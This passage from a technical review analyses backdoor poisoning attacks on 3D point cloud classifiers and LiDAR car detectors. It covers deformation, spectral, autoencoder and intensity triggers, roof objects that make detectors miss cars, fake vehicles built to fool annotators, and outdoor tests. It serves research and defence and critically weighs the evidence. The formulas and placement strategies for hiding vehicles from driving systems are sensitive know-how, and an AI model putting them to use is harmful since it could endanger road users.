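where $m(x)$ is the weighted mean of the anchors as seen from $x$. With a single anchor, $m$ is the same for every point, and the formula becomes an ordinary rotation and scaling of the whole object. The bending comes from the way $m$ changes from place to place.

The published settings are 16 anchors, 5 degrees about each of the three axes and a scaling factor of 5. With these settings, the formula roughly doubles the radius of a unit sphere with anchors spread evenly over it, but Gao and colleagues report small distortions. They presumably rescaled the clouds to unit size afterwards, leaving only the uneven part of the deformation.

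The procedure chooses anchors separately for each object, starting at a random point of the cloud and repeatedly adding the point farthest from those already chosen. All poisoned objects share $R$ and $S$, but each bends differently, so the network has to learn a type of distortion instead of one displacement. In plots of the poisoned network's internal features, the bent objects form their own cluster, separate from every class. Gao and colleagues do not isolate the cue that causes this separation.

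IRBA poisons 10% of the training set, twice as much as Li and colleagues' attacks. Gao and colleagues count success only over objects outside the target class, a stricter definition than Li and colleagues'. On ModelNet40, IRBA's success rate was 93.2% against PointNet, 95.7% against PointNet++, 94.0% against DGCNN and 94.6% against PointCNN. A much weaker setting, 2 degrees and a factor of 2, still had a 90% success rate on ModelNet10. Using fewer anchors raised the success rate but made the deformation easier to see.

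### Triggers computed from the object itself

*Spectral* attacks hide the change in a different description of the shape. In the usual construction, a program links each point to its neighbours and writes the links as a matrix, the graph Laplacian. The eigenvectors $U$ of this matrix act as frequencies for that particular shape. Slow ones describe the overall form and fast ones the fine detail. The attacker converts the coordinates to this form, applies a function $g$ and converts back:

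$$T(X)=U\,g\big(U^{\top}X\big).$$

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain* (2024) describes an attack that trains the trigger function and the victim network in alternating updates. The attacker must therefore run the training, for example as an employee of a contracted service. The paper claims the best stealth of its time, measured by geometric distance, human evaluation and change in the spectrum. Feng and colleagues' 2025 patch-wise attack uses surface curvature to keep its changes local.

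Bian, Tian and Liu (2024), in *iBA*, let an autoencoder make the trigger. The attacker passes the object through it and uses the rebuilt cloud as the poisoned sample:

$$T(X)=D\big(E(X)\big),$$

with $E$ the encoder and $D$ the decoder. The autoencoder is FoldingNet, which rebuilds a shape by folding a flat grid of points around it. In the version that Yang and colleagues reproduced, 2,048 input points came back as a grid of 2,025. The result looks like the original with small errors that differ from object to object, and the classifier learns to recognise these folding errors.

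iBA's success depends on the victim network. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (Ning, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which lists iBA under its earlier title, MirrorAttack, tested it at a 5% poisoning rate. The attack succeeded on 95.6% to 99.9% of ModelNet40 inputs for five networks but on 64.8% for PointNet. The lower rate fits PointNet's neglect of local shape, where a folded grid would leave most of its traces.

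### Leaving the shape alone

Ning and colleagues' own attack, SRBA, does not move any points. Many networks read more than coordinates, for example LiDAR intensity or the surface normal (the direction a surface faces) that comes with a CAD model. Write each point as a position $p$ and its extra features $f$. The attacker picks a spread-out subset $Q$ of the points and adds the same constant $s$ to the features of each:

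$$(p_j,f_j)\;\mapsto\;\big(p_j,\ \mathrm{clip}(f_j+s)\big)\quad\text{for } j\in Q,$$

where "clip" keeps the values within their normal range. The network learns to notice that the distribution of intensities or normals is unlike that of any ordinary object.

To find $s$, the attacker trains a surrogate for a few epochs with each candidate shift and scores the shift by the training loss on the poisoned clouds, plus a penalty on the size of $s$. Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on the results so far, keeps the number of trials low. The search is mostly a convenience, because most of the random shifts tried in 50 runs also worked. Shifting only 100 points per cloud still gave about 80% success.

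SRBA also worked, though less often, when Ning and colleagues assigned different wrong classes to different poisoned objects. In the usual set-up, every triggered object goes to one class, so the network can ignore the shape once it detects the trigger. The new test was harder because the trigger alone no longer determined the answer. The success rate fell to between 73% and 83% on KITTI, and to 39% for DGCNN on ModelNet40.

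Their comparison is the most useful one available because it runs five attacks at the same 5% poisoning rate on the same six networks. The KITTI data comes from a real LiDAR, but the triggers are digital. The last two columns give the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the distribution of the poisoned clouds is from that of the clean ones.

| Trigger | Success on ModelNet40, lowest to highest (%) | Success on KITTI, lowest to highest (%) | Distance, ModelNet40 | Distance, KITTI |
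|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball (PointBA-I) | 98.4–99.9 | 93.1–100.0 | 1.03 | 5.05 |
| Rotation (PointBA-O) | 73.6–94.0 | 62.8–91.9 | 0.24 | 1.17 |
| Local bending (IRBA) | 69.7–94.1 | 59.3–89.5 | 1.40 | 6.03 |
| Autoencoder (iBA) | 64.8–99.9 | 86.1–99.5 | 0.59 | 2.67 |
| Feature shift (SRBA) | 94.4–99.1 | 98.4–99.5 | 2.89 | 2.53 |

IRBA did worse here than in Gao and colleagues' own tests, most likely because it used half as much poisoned data. Its attack success rate against PointNet on ModelNet40 was 78.6%, compared with 93.2% in their tests.

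### A subtle trigger has less force

The table leaves out a drawback that appears when the victim has to do more than choose a label. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested the ball, IRBA and iBA on autoencoders. The attacker poisons 10% of the training objects, aiming to make the autoencoder output a chosen shape, such as a monitor, when given a triggered object. They report the Chamfer distance (defined below) between the output and the target shape, in thousandths, instead of a success rate.

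On ModelNet40 with FoldingNet as the victim, that distance was 1.1 for the ball, 1.4 for iBA and 5.9 for IRBA. On ShapeNetPart, a dataset with 16 classes, it was 1.6, 4.7 and 22.1. The same networks rebuilt clean objects with an error of 4 to 6, so the ball worked very well and IRBA on ShapeNetPart failed by a wide margin. IRBA does badly because it leaves nearly all of the object's original geometry intact. When Yang and colleagues used fewer anchors, which bent the objects more, the output moved from the original shape toward the target.

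Their remedy adds a term to the training loss that pushes the codes of poisoned objects toward a single bell-shaped distribution, so the codes retain less information about each object's original class. On ShapeNetPart this cut IRBA's distance from 22.1 to 13.8, but it also slightly raised the error on clean objects, from 5.9 to 6.5. The attacker has to control the training procedure, and the effect on models that reuse a poisoned encoder is untested.

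### Imperceptible to whom?

The titles and abstracts of these papers claim that the triggers are imperceptible or invisible. The most obvious person to deceive is an auditor checking the training set, for whom the labels matter more than the trigger. IRBA on ModelNet40 labels about 980 objects from other classes as "toilet", while an average class has about 250 training objects. Anyone who opened the toilet folder would find it full of chairs, airplanes and lamps, however faint the trigger. Faintness helps more in attacks that keep the labels correct, which a later section covers, and when somebody checks the inputs of a finished model.

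The usual numerical yardstick is the Chamfer distance. In its common form, it finds the nearest point in the other cloud for every point and averages the squared gaps in both directions:

$$\mathrm{CD}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\min_{y\in Y}\lVert x-y\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\min_{x\in X}\lVert x-y\rVert^2 .$$

On ModelNet40, Gao and colleagues report distances of 0.0114 for the ball, 0.0013 for the rotation and 0.0052 for their own trigger. If they used the squared form, 0.0052 corresponds to a typical gap of about 5% of the radius of the object's enclosing sphere, or a little over 10 centimetres on a car. The measure does not capture movement along the surface. If a round bowl is turned about its axis, the distance stays near zero even though almost every point has moved.

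It also needs the untouched original, which the auditor normally doesn't have. An auditor who had it could find every altered object, however small the change, by comparing the files.

Gao and colleagues also showed 20 participants a mix of clean and poisoned clouds and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that some had been modified. The ball scored 4.8 to 4.9 on the three datasets. IRBA scored 2.2, 2.4 and 1.4, and the plain rotation scored 2.8, 1.9 and 1.7, so neither was consistently harder to spot. The paper gives no ratings for sets of clean clouds alone, so it is hard to tell whether a 2 means mild suspicion or is just the usual answer. The participants also didn't know the dataset's standard pose. Someone who knew that every chair in ModelNet faces the same way could find rotated ones with a short script.

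NRBdoor's measure, $\gamma$, describes the transformation matrix, not the object. The printed formula adds signed entries, so the positive and negative entries of an ordinary rotation nearly cancel. With absolute values, a 10-degree rotation has a $\gamma$ of 0.38, about the same as the 0.4 to 0.5 that Fan and colleagues needed on point clouds. They had to raise $\gamma$ to 2.2 for one small mesh dataset, and they concede that the pattern was then poorly hidden.

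SRBA's trigger is invisible in a viewer that shows only point positions, but by Ning and colleagues' Wasserstein distance, the default trigger makes the largest change of any attack on ModelNet40. A smaller shift reduces the distance to 0.73 on ModelNet40 and 0.63 on KITTI, the lowest of any attack on KITTI, with little loss of success (92.1% and 98.6% against PointNet). The right tool would still expose the trigger in many cases. A viewer that colours points by intensity could show the shift as a change of shade, and on CAD data a program can recompute the normals from the surface and compare them with the stored ones.

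### Could a car on the road carry one?

Once a vehicle is driving, people look at the other cars and hardly anybody looks at its point clouds, so a trigger has to be something a real car can have without drawing attention.

A rotation about the vertical axis makes a poor trigger because vehicles face every direction. A network that reads cars as the sensor records them already has correctly labelled examples at every heading, so an extra 10 degrees does not mark a car as unusual. If the system first rotates each car to a standard heading, it removes the trigger, but an error in estimating the heading could set off the backdoor by accident. The rotation trigger's lower success on KITTI is consistent with this, though real scans differ from CAD models in other ways too.

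Li and colleagues motivate the attack with a different case, a car tilted slightly upwards that the network takes for a plant. Their main experiments turn objects about the vertical axis, but they report comparable results for other axes. Such a tilt is at least possible, since raising the front wheels of a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase by about 24 centimetres tilts it by 5 degrees. But a car on a street with a 9% gradient has about the same tilt relative to a sensor on level ground. Training data that included hilly streets would teach the network to ignore the trigger, and without them an ordinary car on a hill could activate the backdoor.

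Slanting a single object is harder. An off-diagonal entry of 0.1 in NRBdoor's matrix can shift the roof of a 1.5-metre-high car 15 centimetres sideways relative to its wheels. Sensor miscalibration can produce such a slant, as Fan and colleagues point out, but it would slant every object in the scene.

IRBA requires an object bent smoothly along its whole length. Gao and colleagues suggest using 3D printing or laser spoofing to carry out the attack in traffic, but state that they ran all their experiments in the laboratory. A printed shell could work for something the size of a traffic cone. For a car, the attacker would have to reshape the bodywork by about as much as in the worked example, which any passer-by would notice.

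The spectral and autoencoder triggers are applied in software to a finished point cloud. To use them against a moving vehicle, the attacker would need to run software between the sensor and the network, where it would be easier to delete a car from the data. These triggers make more sense against services that accept point cloud files from strangers.

Of these triggers, the intensity shift comes closest to something a real car could have, because paint, film or tape changes how strongly a surface reflects without changing its shape. A later section covers experiments with such materials. Ning and colleagues added a constant to the intensity by computer, whereas a coating would multiply the returned power. Its effect would therefore fade as the car gets farther away, unless the sensor corrects for distance. Their KITTI point clouds also had at least 1,024 points each, far more than a distant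 car returns.

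## How is a 3D detector taught to overlook a vehicle?

The attacks on classifiers all changed an object's single label. The annotation of a driving scene is a list of boxes, so an attacker who wants a detector to miss a particular car edits only that car's entry.

### Deleting a box or changing its size

A detector gives a confidence score $s$, between 0 and 1, to many candidate positions in a scene. Training pushes the score up at positions on a labelled car and down everywhere else. In the common cross-entropy form, the loss at one position is

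$$L=\begin{cases}-\ln s & \text{if the position lies on a labelled car,}\\ -\ln(1-s) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Deleting a car's box from the training labels changes the training target for the positions on that car from car to background. If the network has learned from other frames to recognize cars and gives this one a score of 0.9, deleting the box raises the loss about 22-fold, from 0.11 to 2.30. Lowering the scores of all cars would reduce this loss but raise the loss on every car that still has a box. Training can reach a lower total loss by making the score depend on the trigger, which the cars without boxes share and the others lack.

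Zhang and colleagues attach the trigger to a random two-thirds of the vehicles in each poisoned frame and delete only those vehicles' boxes. The network therefore has to connect a missing box with a ball on that particular vehicle's roof, rather than with a ball anywhere in the scene.

A driving system discards boxes below some confidence cut-off, so the attack succeeds once the car's score drops below it, even if the score stays above zero.

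The other option is to keep the box and falsify its dimensions, which *MOBA* calls a resizing attack. The attacker leaves the confidence part of the loss unchanged and alters the part that compares the predicted box with the labelled one. If the detector predicts a box half as long as a 4.5-metre car, with the same centre, the rear bumper appears 1.1 metres farther away than it is. That could matter in close traffic, but it is a milder error than missing the car entirely.

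The two attacks are hard to tell apart by detection scores. KITTI counts a car as found only if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of their combined volume. A box 12% too small in every dimension fails, even if its centre and heading are perfect. For a 4.5-metre car, that is a box 3.96 metres long.

*MOBA* also defines "attack success rate" differently for each attack. For disappearance, it is the share of boxes that vanish. For resizing, it is the proportion by which the boxes shrink, apparently on average. A resizing rate of 90% may therefore mean that the boxes lost 90% of their size, and it doesn't show how many cars were affected.

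### An object on the roof

Zhang and colleagues focus on hiding a parked or moving car from an approaching vehicle. They rule out moving or deleting the car's own points, because that would require changing the car's physical shape. Their trigger is an extra cluster of points from an ordinary object, such as a ball or a bag. They place the object on the car's roof, where an attacker can easily put it and other vehicles seldom block it from view.

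To make the cluster realistic, they calculate where the laser beams would strike the object, so its points lie only on the side facing the sensor and are spaced roughly as in a real scan. They also account for the angle between sensor and object, so that the backdoor works when the victim approaches from different directions.

The attacker then has to choose a spot on the roof. Zhang and colleagues train a surrogate detector with the same architecture as the victim's and solve

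$$\max_{\tau_c}\ \sum_{x\in S_t} D\big(f(x),\,f(x-v+v')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(\tau_c,v_c)<\epsilon .$$

Here $\tau_c$ is the centre of the trigger, $v_c$ is the centre of the car, and $S_t$ is a set of the attacker's clean scenes. The expression $x-v+v'$ is the scene $x$ with the car's points $v$ replaced by $v'$, the same car with the trigger on it. The function $f$ averages the surrogate's internal features over the region of the car, and $D$ is the Euclidean distance between two sets of features. The constraint keeps the trigger on the roof. The search therefore looks for the trigger position that changes the surrogate's features for the car the most.

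To attack classifiers, Xiang and colleagues looked for a trigger location that pushed a surrogate model toward a chosen class. A disappearance attack has no chosen class, so any location that greatly changes the surrogate's response will do. The victim detector then learns to overlook vehicles with the trigger because their boxes have been deleted from its training labels.

PIXOR, the detector in most of these experiments, sorts the points into cells and records only whether each cell contains a point. Because this step doesn't produce gradients that the search can use, Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation during the search.

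The clean training set had 3,187 KITTI frames, and the surrogate trained on other KITTI frames. At a poisoning rate of 14%, the attacker contributed roughly 450 to 520 altered frames, depending on whether the rate refers to the clean or the combined set. To test the attack, the researchers put a ball on the roof of every vehicle in 100 validation frames. The attack success rate is the share of these vehicles that the backdoored detector misses. The researchers also report the loss of recall on clean data, which is the drop in the share of vehicles detected compared with a detector trained without poison.

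| Ball radius | Success, random roof position | Success, optimised position | Recall lost on clean data, optimised position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 53% | 71% | 2 points |
| 0.3 m | 60% | 85% | 1 point |
| 0.4 m | 74% | 92% | 7 points |

The optimised position was better by 18 to 25 percentage points. The attack also worked with fewer poisoned frames, though less well. With the 0.4-metre ball, the success rate was above 50% when 2% of frames were poisoned (about 65 frames) and above 70% at 6%. Recall fell by less than 10 points throughout. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so these figures don't show whether the poisoned detectors also reported more cars that weren't there.

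At the 14% rate, the attack also hid vehicles from two other detectors, 83% from PointPillars and 63% from VoxelNet. Zhang and colleagues suggest that VoxelNet resisted the attack better because its training includes random changes to the data, which help the network learn more robust features of vehicles. They did not test this by training VoxelNet without these changes.

Moving the ball 0.1 to 0.3 metres from the chosen spot at test time lowered the attack's success only slightly. Changing the trigger object had a larger effect, as the next table shows for three detectors, each trained with a different trigger. The ball has a radius of 0.4 metres, the cylinder is 0.8 metres high and 0.8 metres wide, and the cube has sides of 0.4 metres.

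| Object on the roof at test time | Trained with ball | Trained with cylinder | Trained with cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 92% | 80% | 91% |
| Cylinder | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Cube | 52% | 39% | 68% |

Zhang and colleagues treat this as a comparison of shapes, but the cube is also much smaller, with about a third of the ball's area when seen face-on. The detector trained with the cube missed 68% of cars carrying the cube and 91% of cars carrying the ball, although its training had not included the ball. Likewise, a detector trained with a 0.3-metre ball missed 85% of cars carrying that ball and 94% of cars carrying a 0.4-metre one.

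A bigger object worked better than the one the attacker had trained with. The network may have learned a loose rule, such as "a dense lump above the roof means no car", which a larger lump satisfies more fully. Alternatively, a large object on the roof may disturb even a detector that has not been poisoned.

### Cars that are not cars

A single missing box could be an annotator's oversight, but anyone who opens a poisoned frame can see that most of its vehicles have had their boxes deleted. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a second version in which every real car keeps its box. They put the trigger on fake vehicles, which are clusters of points that resemble a car to the network but not to a person.

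They make a fake vehicle $v_f$ by starting from a real one, shifting each of its points by a little random noise, and then adjusting the shifts to solve

$$\min_{v_f}\ D\big(f(x),\,f(x-v+v_f)\big)-\lambda\,d_v(v,v_f).$$

The first term keeps the surrogate's features close to those of the real car. The second rewards a different appearance, measured by dividing the space around the car into small cells, marking each as occupied or empty, and comparing the surrogate's pattern with the real car's. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and a limit on the shifts keeps the points from scattering too far.

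A strange clump of points in the middle of an empty road would still attract attention, so the method looks for a part of the scene where the points are about as dense as in the fake vehicle, such as roadside clutter, and replaces them with the fake vehicle's points. It places the trigger on top, in the position worked out for real cars. Since no real car is there, the missing box looks correct to an annotator.

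This version is weaker. It succeeded 63% of the time with one fake vehicle for each real one in the poisoned frames, 70% with two and 75% with three, compared with 92% for simple deletion. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the remaining difference in features between fake and real cars. Another possible reason is that every fake vehicle in the training data carries the trigger and lacks a box. The network can therefore learn to ignore fakes by their odd shape alone, and what it learns that way doesn't carry over to a real car with a ball on it.

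To test whether people would notice, the researchers recruited 50 participants on Prolific, an online survey platform. They showed participants 50 frames containing 213 fake vehicles, with ten people viewing each frame, and asked them to identify all the vehicles. The participants picked out the fakes in only 13.5% of the judgements.

That rate is low for a single cluster, but an attacker has to hide hundreds of frames. The survey frames had about four fakes each. If a reviewer had a 13.5% chance of noticing each fake independently, they would find at least one in nearly half of the frames. Over 450 poisoned frames, they would notice about 250 car-like clusters without boxes, each with an object of the same shape on top. Trained annotators might also do better than survey participants, especially if they can compare the cloud with the camera image, where the fake vehicles do not appear.

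The fakes have nearly the same features as real cars, which may also help to expose them, because a detector trained on other data should report cars at some of those places. A developer could inspect every confident detection that has no matching box. The same check would find ordinary cars whose boxes were deleted. How well it exposes the fakes depends on whether they also resemble cars to a network other than the surrogate they were tuned on, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

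### BadLiDet

*BadLiDet* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2023) presents a simpler attack on LiDAR detectors. Parsons and Li report that it adds small perturbations directly to the raw point cloud, does not depend on a particular trigger shape, and is highly successful across several detector architectures. They also class it as a dirty-label attack, so the attacker must be able to change annotations, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack.

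*MOBA* is less favourable to BadLiDet, which it counts among the hand-placed, unoptimised triggers whose sparse returns it considers unreliable. Both accounts describe an attack that doesn't search for an ideal trigger, but they differ on how well it works.

The only available comparison between BadLiDet and the roof-object attack is also in *MOBA*. Its experiments re-ran both methods against three detectors, poisoning 15% of the data with the aim of resizing boxes, and tested them on recordings from a real sensor. BadLiDet scored between 40% and 50%, and the roof-object attack between 34% and 43%. (The text of *MOBA* swaps the two methods' figures for one detector and presents them as averages, but its results table is consistent.)

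These numbers compare only the poisoning procedures, so they can't be used to rank the original attacks. To make the comparison uniform, *MOBA* gave every method the same trigger, a small rectangular sign on the rear window. This sign replaced the large roof object used in one attack and the freely shaped perturbation used in the other. *MOBA* also changed the goal from disappearance to resizing.

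### What would a clean detector have done?

Zhang and colleagues looked inside one of their poisoned PIXORs to find out how the ball hides a car. PIXOR's input is a grid of cells $g_i$, each 1 if it contains a point and 0 if it is empty. For a car from KITTI, they computed the gradient of the detector's confidence $s$ with respect to each cell,

$$G_i=\frac{\partial s}{\partial g_i},$$

and drew the values as a map seen from above. Where $G_i$ is positive, a point in that cell would raise the confidence that a car is present. Where it is negative, a point would lower it. With the trigger in place, the map had large negative values at the trigger's location, so the network was treating the ball as evidence against the car.

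The map helps illustrate the mechanism but has two weaknesses. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while a cell can only jump from 0 to 1, so a large negative gradient doesn't necessarily mean a large fall in confidence. More importantly, there is no matching map from a detector trained on clean data. Roof objects are rare in KITTI, so a clean PIXOR might also give a lower confidence score to a car with points above its roof.

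The success rates have the same gap. Zhang and colleagues trained a clean detector to measure the loss of recall, but they report its performance only on scenes without the trigger. They did not test it with the ball, either digitally or on the road.

Four miss rates are needed to isolate the backdoor. Let $M$ be the share of cars that a detector misses, with a first index for the poisoned ($p$) or clean ($c$) detector and a second for cars with the object or without. The effect that only the combination of poisoning and object produces is

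$$B=\big(M_{p,\text{with}}-M_{p,\text{without}}\big)-\big(M_{c,\text{with}}-M_{c,\text{without}}\big).$$

For the 0.4-metre ball, $M_{p,\text{with}}$ is 92%, and the loss of recall on clean data, $M_{p,\text{without}}-M_{c,\text{without}}$, is 7 points. If both figures apply to the same cars, then $B=85\%-M_{c,\text{with}}$. The only unknown is $M_{c,\text{with}}$, the share of cars carrying the ball that a clean detector misses.

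That number includes some cars the model would have missed without the ball. Zhang and colleagues count every car the poisoned model misses, and detectors miss some cars anyway, particularly distant ones with few points.

The rest can be estimated from work on evasion attacks. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) put simulated objects on the roofs of KITTI cars and tested unpoisoned detectors, including PIXOR. An object with an optimised shape hid 77.3% of the cars that PIXOR had detected without it. The rounded starting shape, at least 0.7 metres wide, had little effect on a variant of PIXOR that records the density of points in each cell. Everyday objects were more effective than the starting shape but less effective than the optimised one.

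| Unmodified object on the roof | Cars hidden from a clean PIXOR |
|---|---|
| Canoe | 26.9% |
| Couch | 23.3% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% |
| Bike | 19.6% |
| Table | 18.9% |
| Chair | 14.1% |

The ball is smaller than most of these, so its effect on a clean PIXOR is probably between almost nothing and the canoe's 27%. If the clean detector misses 20% of the cars without any object and the ball hides between 5% and 20% of the others, then $M_{c,\text{with}}$ is between 24% and 36%, and the backdoor accounts for 49 to 61 of the 92 points. For the 0.2-metre ball at random positions, which achieved 53%, the same assumptions attribute only 16 to 28 points to the backdoor. The 20% is a guess, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the main result would hold up under a proper control and that the weaker results might not.

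The advantage of the optimised position over random ones is harder to interpret because part of it could be ordinary evasion. The search picks the spot where the object most disturbs the features of a clean surrogate with the same architecture as the victim, and a position that disturbs one clean PIXOR model may well disturb another. Tu and colleagues found that an object shaped against one PIXOR model hid 53.9% to 73.5% of cars from another with a different random start.

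Other evidence supports the backdoor explanation. With the same ball, the success rate rose from more than 50% to 92% as the poisoning rate went from 2% to 14%. An object's effect on a clean detector can't depend on the poisoning rate, so the increase has to come from the poisoned frames.

Zhang and colleagues' 83% on PointPillars is better evidence of a working backdoor than the 92% on PIXOR, because a foreign object on the roof seems to affect PointPillars much less. The object that Tu and colleagues shaped to fool PIXOR hid only 8.2% of cars from PointPillars. An object optimised against PointPillars itself hid 57.5%, but that required control of the object's whole shape, and Zhang and colleagues optimised only the position of an ordinary ball.

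Later work gives another reason to run the control. *OBJVanish* (2025) used the driving simulator CARLA to study what makes an object hard for LiDAR detectors to find. Changing a single object's attributes did not generally fool detectors, but combining several objects had a stronger effect on most of them. A car with a ball on it is such a combination, although the paper's own attack concerns people with objects.

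Parsons and Li, whose attack leaves the labels correct, compared it with a ball of unoptimised points. When they placed this ball on pedestrians and cyclists, PointPillars missed every one. That comparison isn't an unpoisoned control either, because they had trained the detector on 16 frames containing the random ball. But in those frames the ball sat on cars with correct boxes, so they didn't teach the network to overlook a pedestrian. The likelier cause is the ball itself, which has a radius of one metre and 1,000 points, enough to swamp the few returns from a person. A car returns many more points, so a ball on its roof should interfere less with detection.

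## Do the triggers work with real objects and a real sensor?

Two studies tested poisoned detectors outdoors on LiDAR scans of a car carrying a physical trigger. Zhang and colleagues put ordinary objects on the roof, and *MOBA* reports tests with a small painted sign on the rear window. Both groups poisoned the training data digitally, so the attack depended on how closely the digital trigger matched the sensor's recording of the physical one.

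### Returns, angle, intensity and placement

A ball in a data file can have any number of points. A real one returns only as many as there are pulses to hit it. For a surface that faces the sensor, that is roughly

$$N\approx\frac{A}{r^2\,\Delta\theta\,\Delta\varphi},$$

where $A$ is the area seen face-on, $r$ is the distance, and $\Delta\theta$ and $\Delta\varphi$ are the vertical and horizontal angles between neighbouring pulses, in radians. KITTI's sensor, a Velodyne HDL-64E, has beams about 0.4 degrees apart, according to Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*. Suppose that it also takes a reading every 0.17 degrees as it turns. At 20 metres, each pulse then has about 83 square centimetres to itself. A ball with a radius of 0.4 metres has a face-on area of 0.50 square metres, so it returns about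 60 points. At 50 metres it returns about 10.

| Distance | Gap between beams | Returns from a ball, radius 0.4 m | Returns from a flat sign, 0.2 × 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 7 cm | 243 | 29 |
| 20 m | 14 cm | 61 | 7 |
| 30 m | 21 cm | 27 | 3 |
| 50 m | 35 cm | 10 | 1 |

These are averages. At 50 metres, two or three rows of points land on the ball, while the sign often lies entirely between two beams. The sign would also return fewer points on a sloping rear window than the table shows, because the table's figures are for a sign that faces the sensor squarely.

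At close range, the sensor can also miss the top of an object on a roof, because the highest beam of the HDL-64E points only 2 degrees above the horizontal. If the sensor is 1.8 metres above the road and the 80-centimetre ball sits on a roof 1.5 metres high, that beam passes below the top of the ball at any distance under about 14 metres. At 5 metres, the sensor would record only the lower 47 centimetres of the ball.

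The viewing angle matters less for a ball, which looks the same from every side, than for a bag or a suitcase. A sign on the rear window is invisible to a vehicle coming from the front.

Intensity is harder to simulate because it depends on both the surface and the sensor. Cheng and colleagues point out that the distribution of reflectivity values varies greatly between LiDAR models, so detectors trained on different datasets may learn inconsistent patterns. The roof-object attack largely avoids this problem when the target is PIXOR, which ignores intensity. The painted-sign attack depends much more on intensity.

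Finally, an attacker places a real object by hand and will miss the intended spot by some centimetres.

### Driving toward a sedan

Zhang and colleagues mounted an Ouster OS1-64 LiDAR on a car, about 1.8 metres above the road. They drove toward the target, a black Honda sedan, from 30 metres away to 5 metres, approaching from the left, the right and behind. The detector was PIXOR, with 14% of its training frames poisoned. The success rate is the share of frames in which PIXOR missed the sedan. The plain attack deleted the boxes of real cars from the training labels, and the disguised attack used the fake vehicles described in the previous section.

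| Object on the roof | Frames with the object | Plain attack | Disguised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bag, 1.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 m | 187 | 96% | 94% |
| Exercise ball, radius 0.4 m | 130 | 97% | 89% |
| Bag, 0.1 m to either side of the chosen spot | 427 | 92% | 89% |
| Ball, moved 0.3 m at random, three times | 152 | 90% | not reported |
| Cardboard cube, 0.4 m, in place of the bag | 194 | 76% | 68% |
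| Suitcase, 0.71 × 0.47 × 0.27 m, in place of the bag | 191 | 76% | 65% |
| Bag, with the sedan moving | 256 | 95% | 93% |
| Ball, with another car passing | 177 | 92% | 90% |

Without the bag, the two poisoned detectors had recall 6 and 7 points lower than a detector trained on clean data. In the example frame from the last test, the detector missed the sedan but still found the passing car.

The bag and the ball still worked after being moved, but a different object did worse, probably partly because of its size. Under the assumptions above, at 20 metres the cardboard cube would return about 19 points and the bag about 50 to 65, depending on which side faces the sensor.

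The ball worked better on the road than in simulation, where the plain attack had hidden 92% of cars and the disguised one 75%. The road test was easier in at least one respect, because the sedan was never more than 30 metres away, while the simulation covered every vehicle in 100 KITTI frames, including distant and partly obscured ones. The change of sensor may also have helped the attacker, since a detector trained on one LiDAR may recognise cars less reliably in scans from another and so be easier to fool.

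The 187 frames are weaker evidence than 187 separate trials would be, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the car drove at 30 kilometres an hour and the LiDAR recorded ten sweeps a second, one approach from 30 metres to 5 would produce about 30 frames, so the 187 frames would come from about six approaches. The sedan was also the only target, and Zhang and colleagues do not report results by weather or speed.

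A per-frame success rate doesn't show whether the sedan stayed hidden. A driving system usually follows objects over time, and a few detections may be enough for it to react. At a 96% success rate, PIXOR still found the sedan in seven or eight of the 187 frames. If each frame were independent, PIXOR would miss the sedan in ten consecutive frames about two-thirds of the time at 96%, but only about 6% of the time at 76%. Real misses come in runs, so these figures are only a guide. The distance at which the detector first found the sedan on each approach would be a more useful measurement.

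### How much of that was the backdoor?

Zhang and colleagues never tested a clean detector on a car with an object on its roof. They could have run one on the outdoor frames with the bag without any more driving.

Cheng and colleagues provide a rough substitute by placing a plain, rounded object on the roofs of KITTI cars and testing five detectors trained on clean data. The object was a sphere scaled by 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 metres, which makes it about as large as the exercise ball, or nearly twice as wide if those figures are radii. Their success rate is the proportional drop in mAP, not the share of cars missed.

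The plain object reduced the 3D score by 10% (SECOND) to 26% (PointPillars). It reduced the overhead score, which ignores the height of the box, by only 1% to 10%. This gap suggests that much of the drop in the 3D score comes from boxes of the wrong height, which a driving system would still treat as cars.

On scans from the CARLA simulator, however, the same object did far more harm to detectors trained on KITTI, with overhead losses of 29% to 44%. Added noise also increased the harm. In one simulated car-following scenario, the object reduced PointPillars' mAP from 0.67 to 0.56 without added noise and from 0.70 to 0.37 with it. Zhang and colleagues also moved a detector from one sensor to another, so the larger figures may be more relevant to their test.

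The formula in the previous section puts the backdoor's own effect at 90 points (96 minus 6), less the share of frames in which a clean detector misses the sedan with the bag on it. If that share is between 29% and 44%, the backdoor accounts for about 46 to 61 points. If the KITTI figures are the better guide, it accounts for 80 or more. The main result looks sound, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The results for the cardboard cube and the suitcase are weaker evidence, because a success rate of 76% leaves between 26 and 41 points if the clean detector misses 29% to 44% of frames.

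### A painted sign on the rear window

*MOBA* replaces the large roof object with a flat sign of about 20 by 30 centimetres that looks like an ordinary car decal. A sign this small returns few points, so the attack relies on their brightness. The rear window is a good place for it because glass usually returns few points, so the sign stands out.

A smooth metal surface reflects light like a mirror. Tilting it by 1 degree turns the reflected beam by 2 degrees, so from 20 metres away the light comes back 70 centimetres to one side of the sensor. On a sloping window, the surface would reflect most of the light upward. A rough, matte surface scatters light in many directions (diffuse reflection), so some of it reaches the sensor from almost any angle.

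*MOBA* describes it with the Oren–Nayar model, a standard formula for rough surfaces:

$$R=\frac{\rho}{\pi}\big(A+B\,\max(0,\cos\Delta\phi)\,\sin\alpha\,\tan\beta\big).$$

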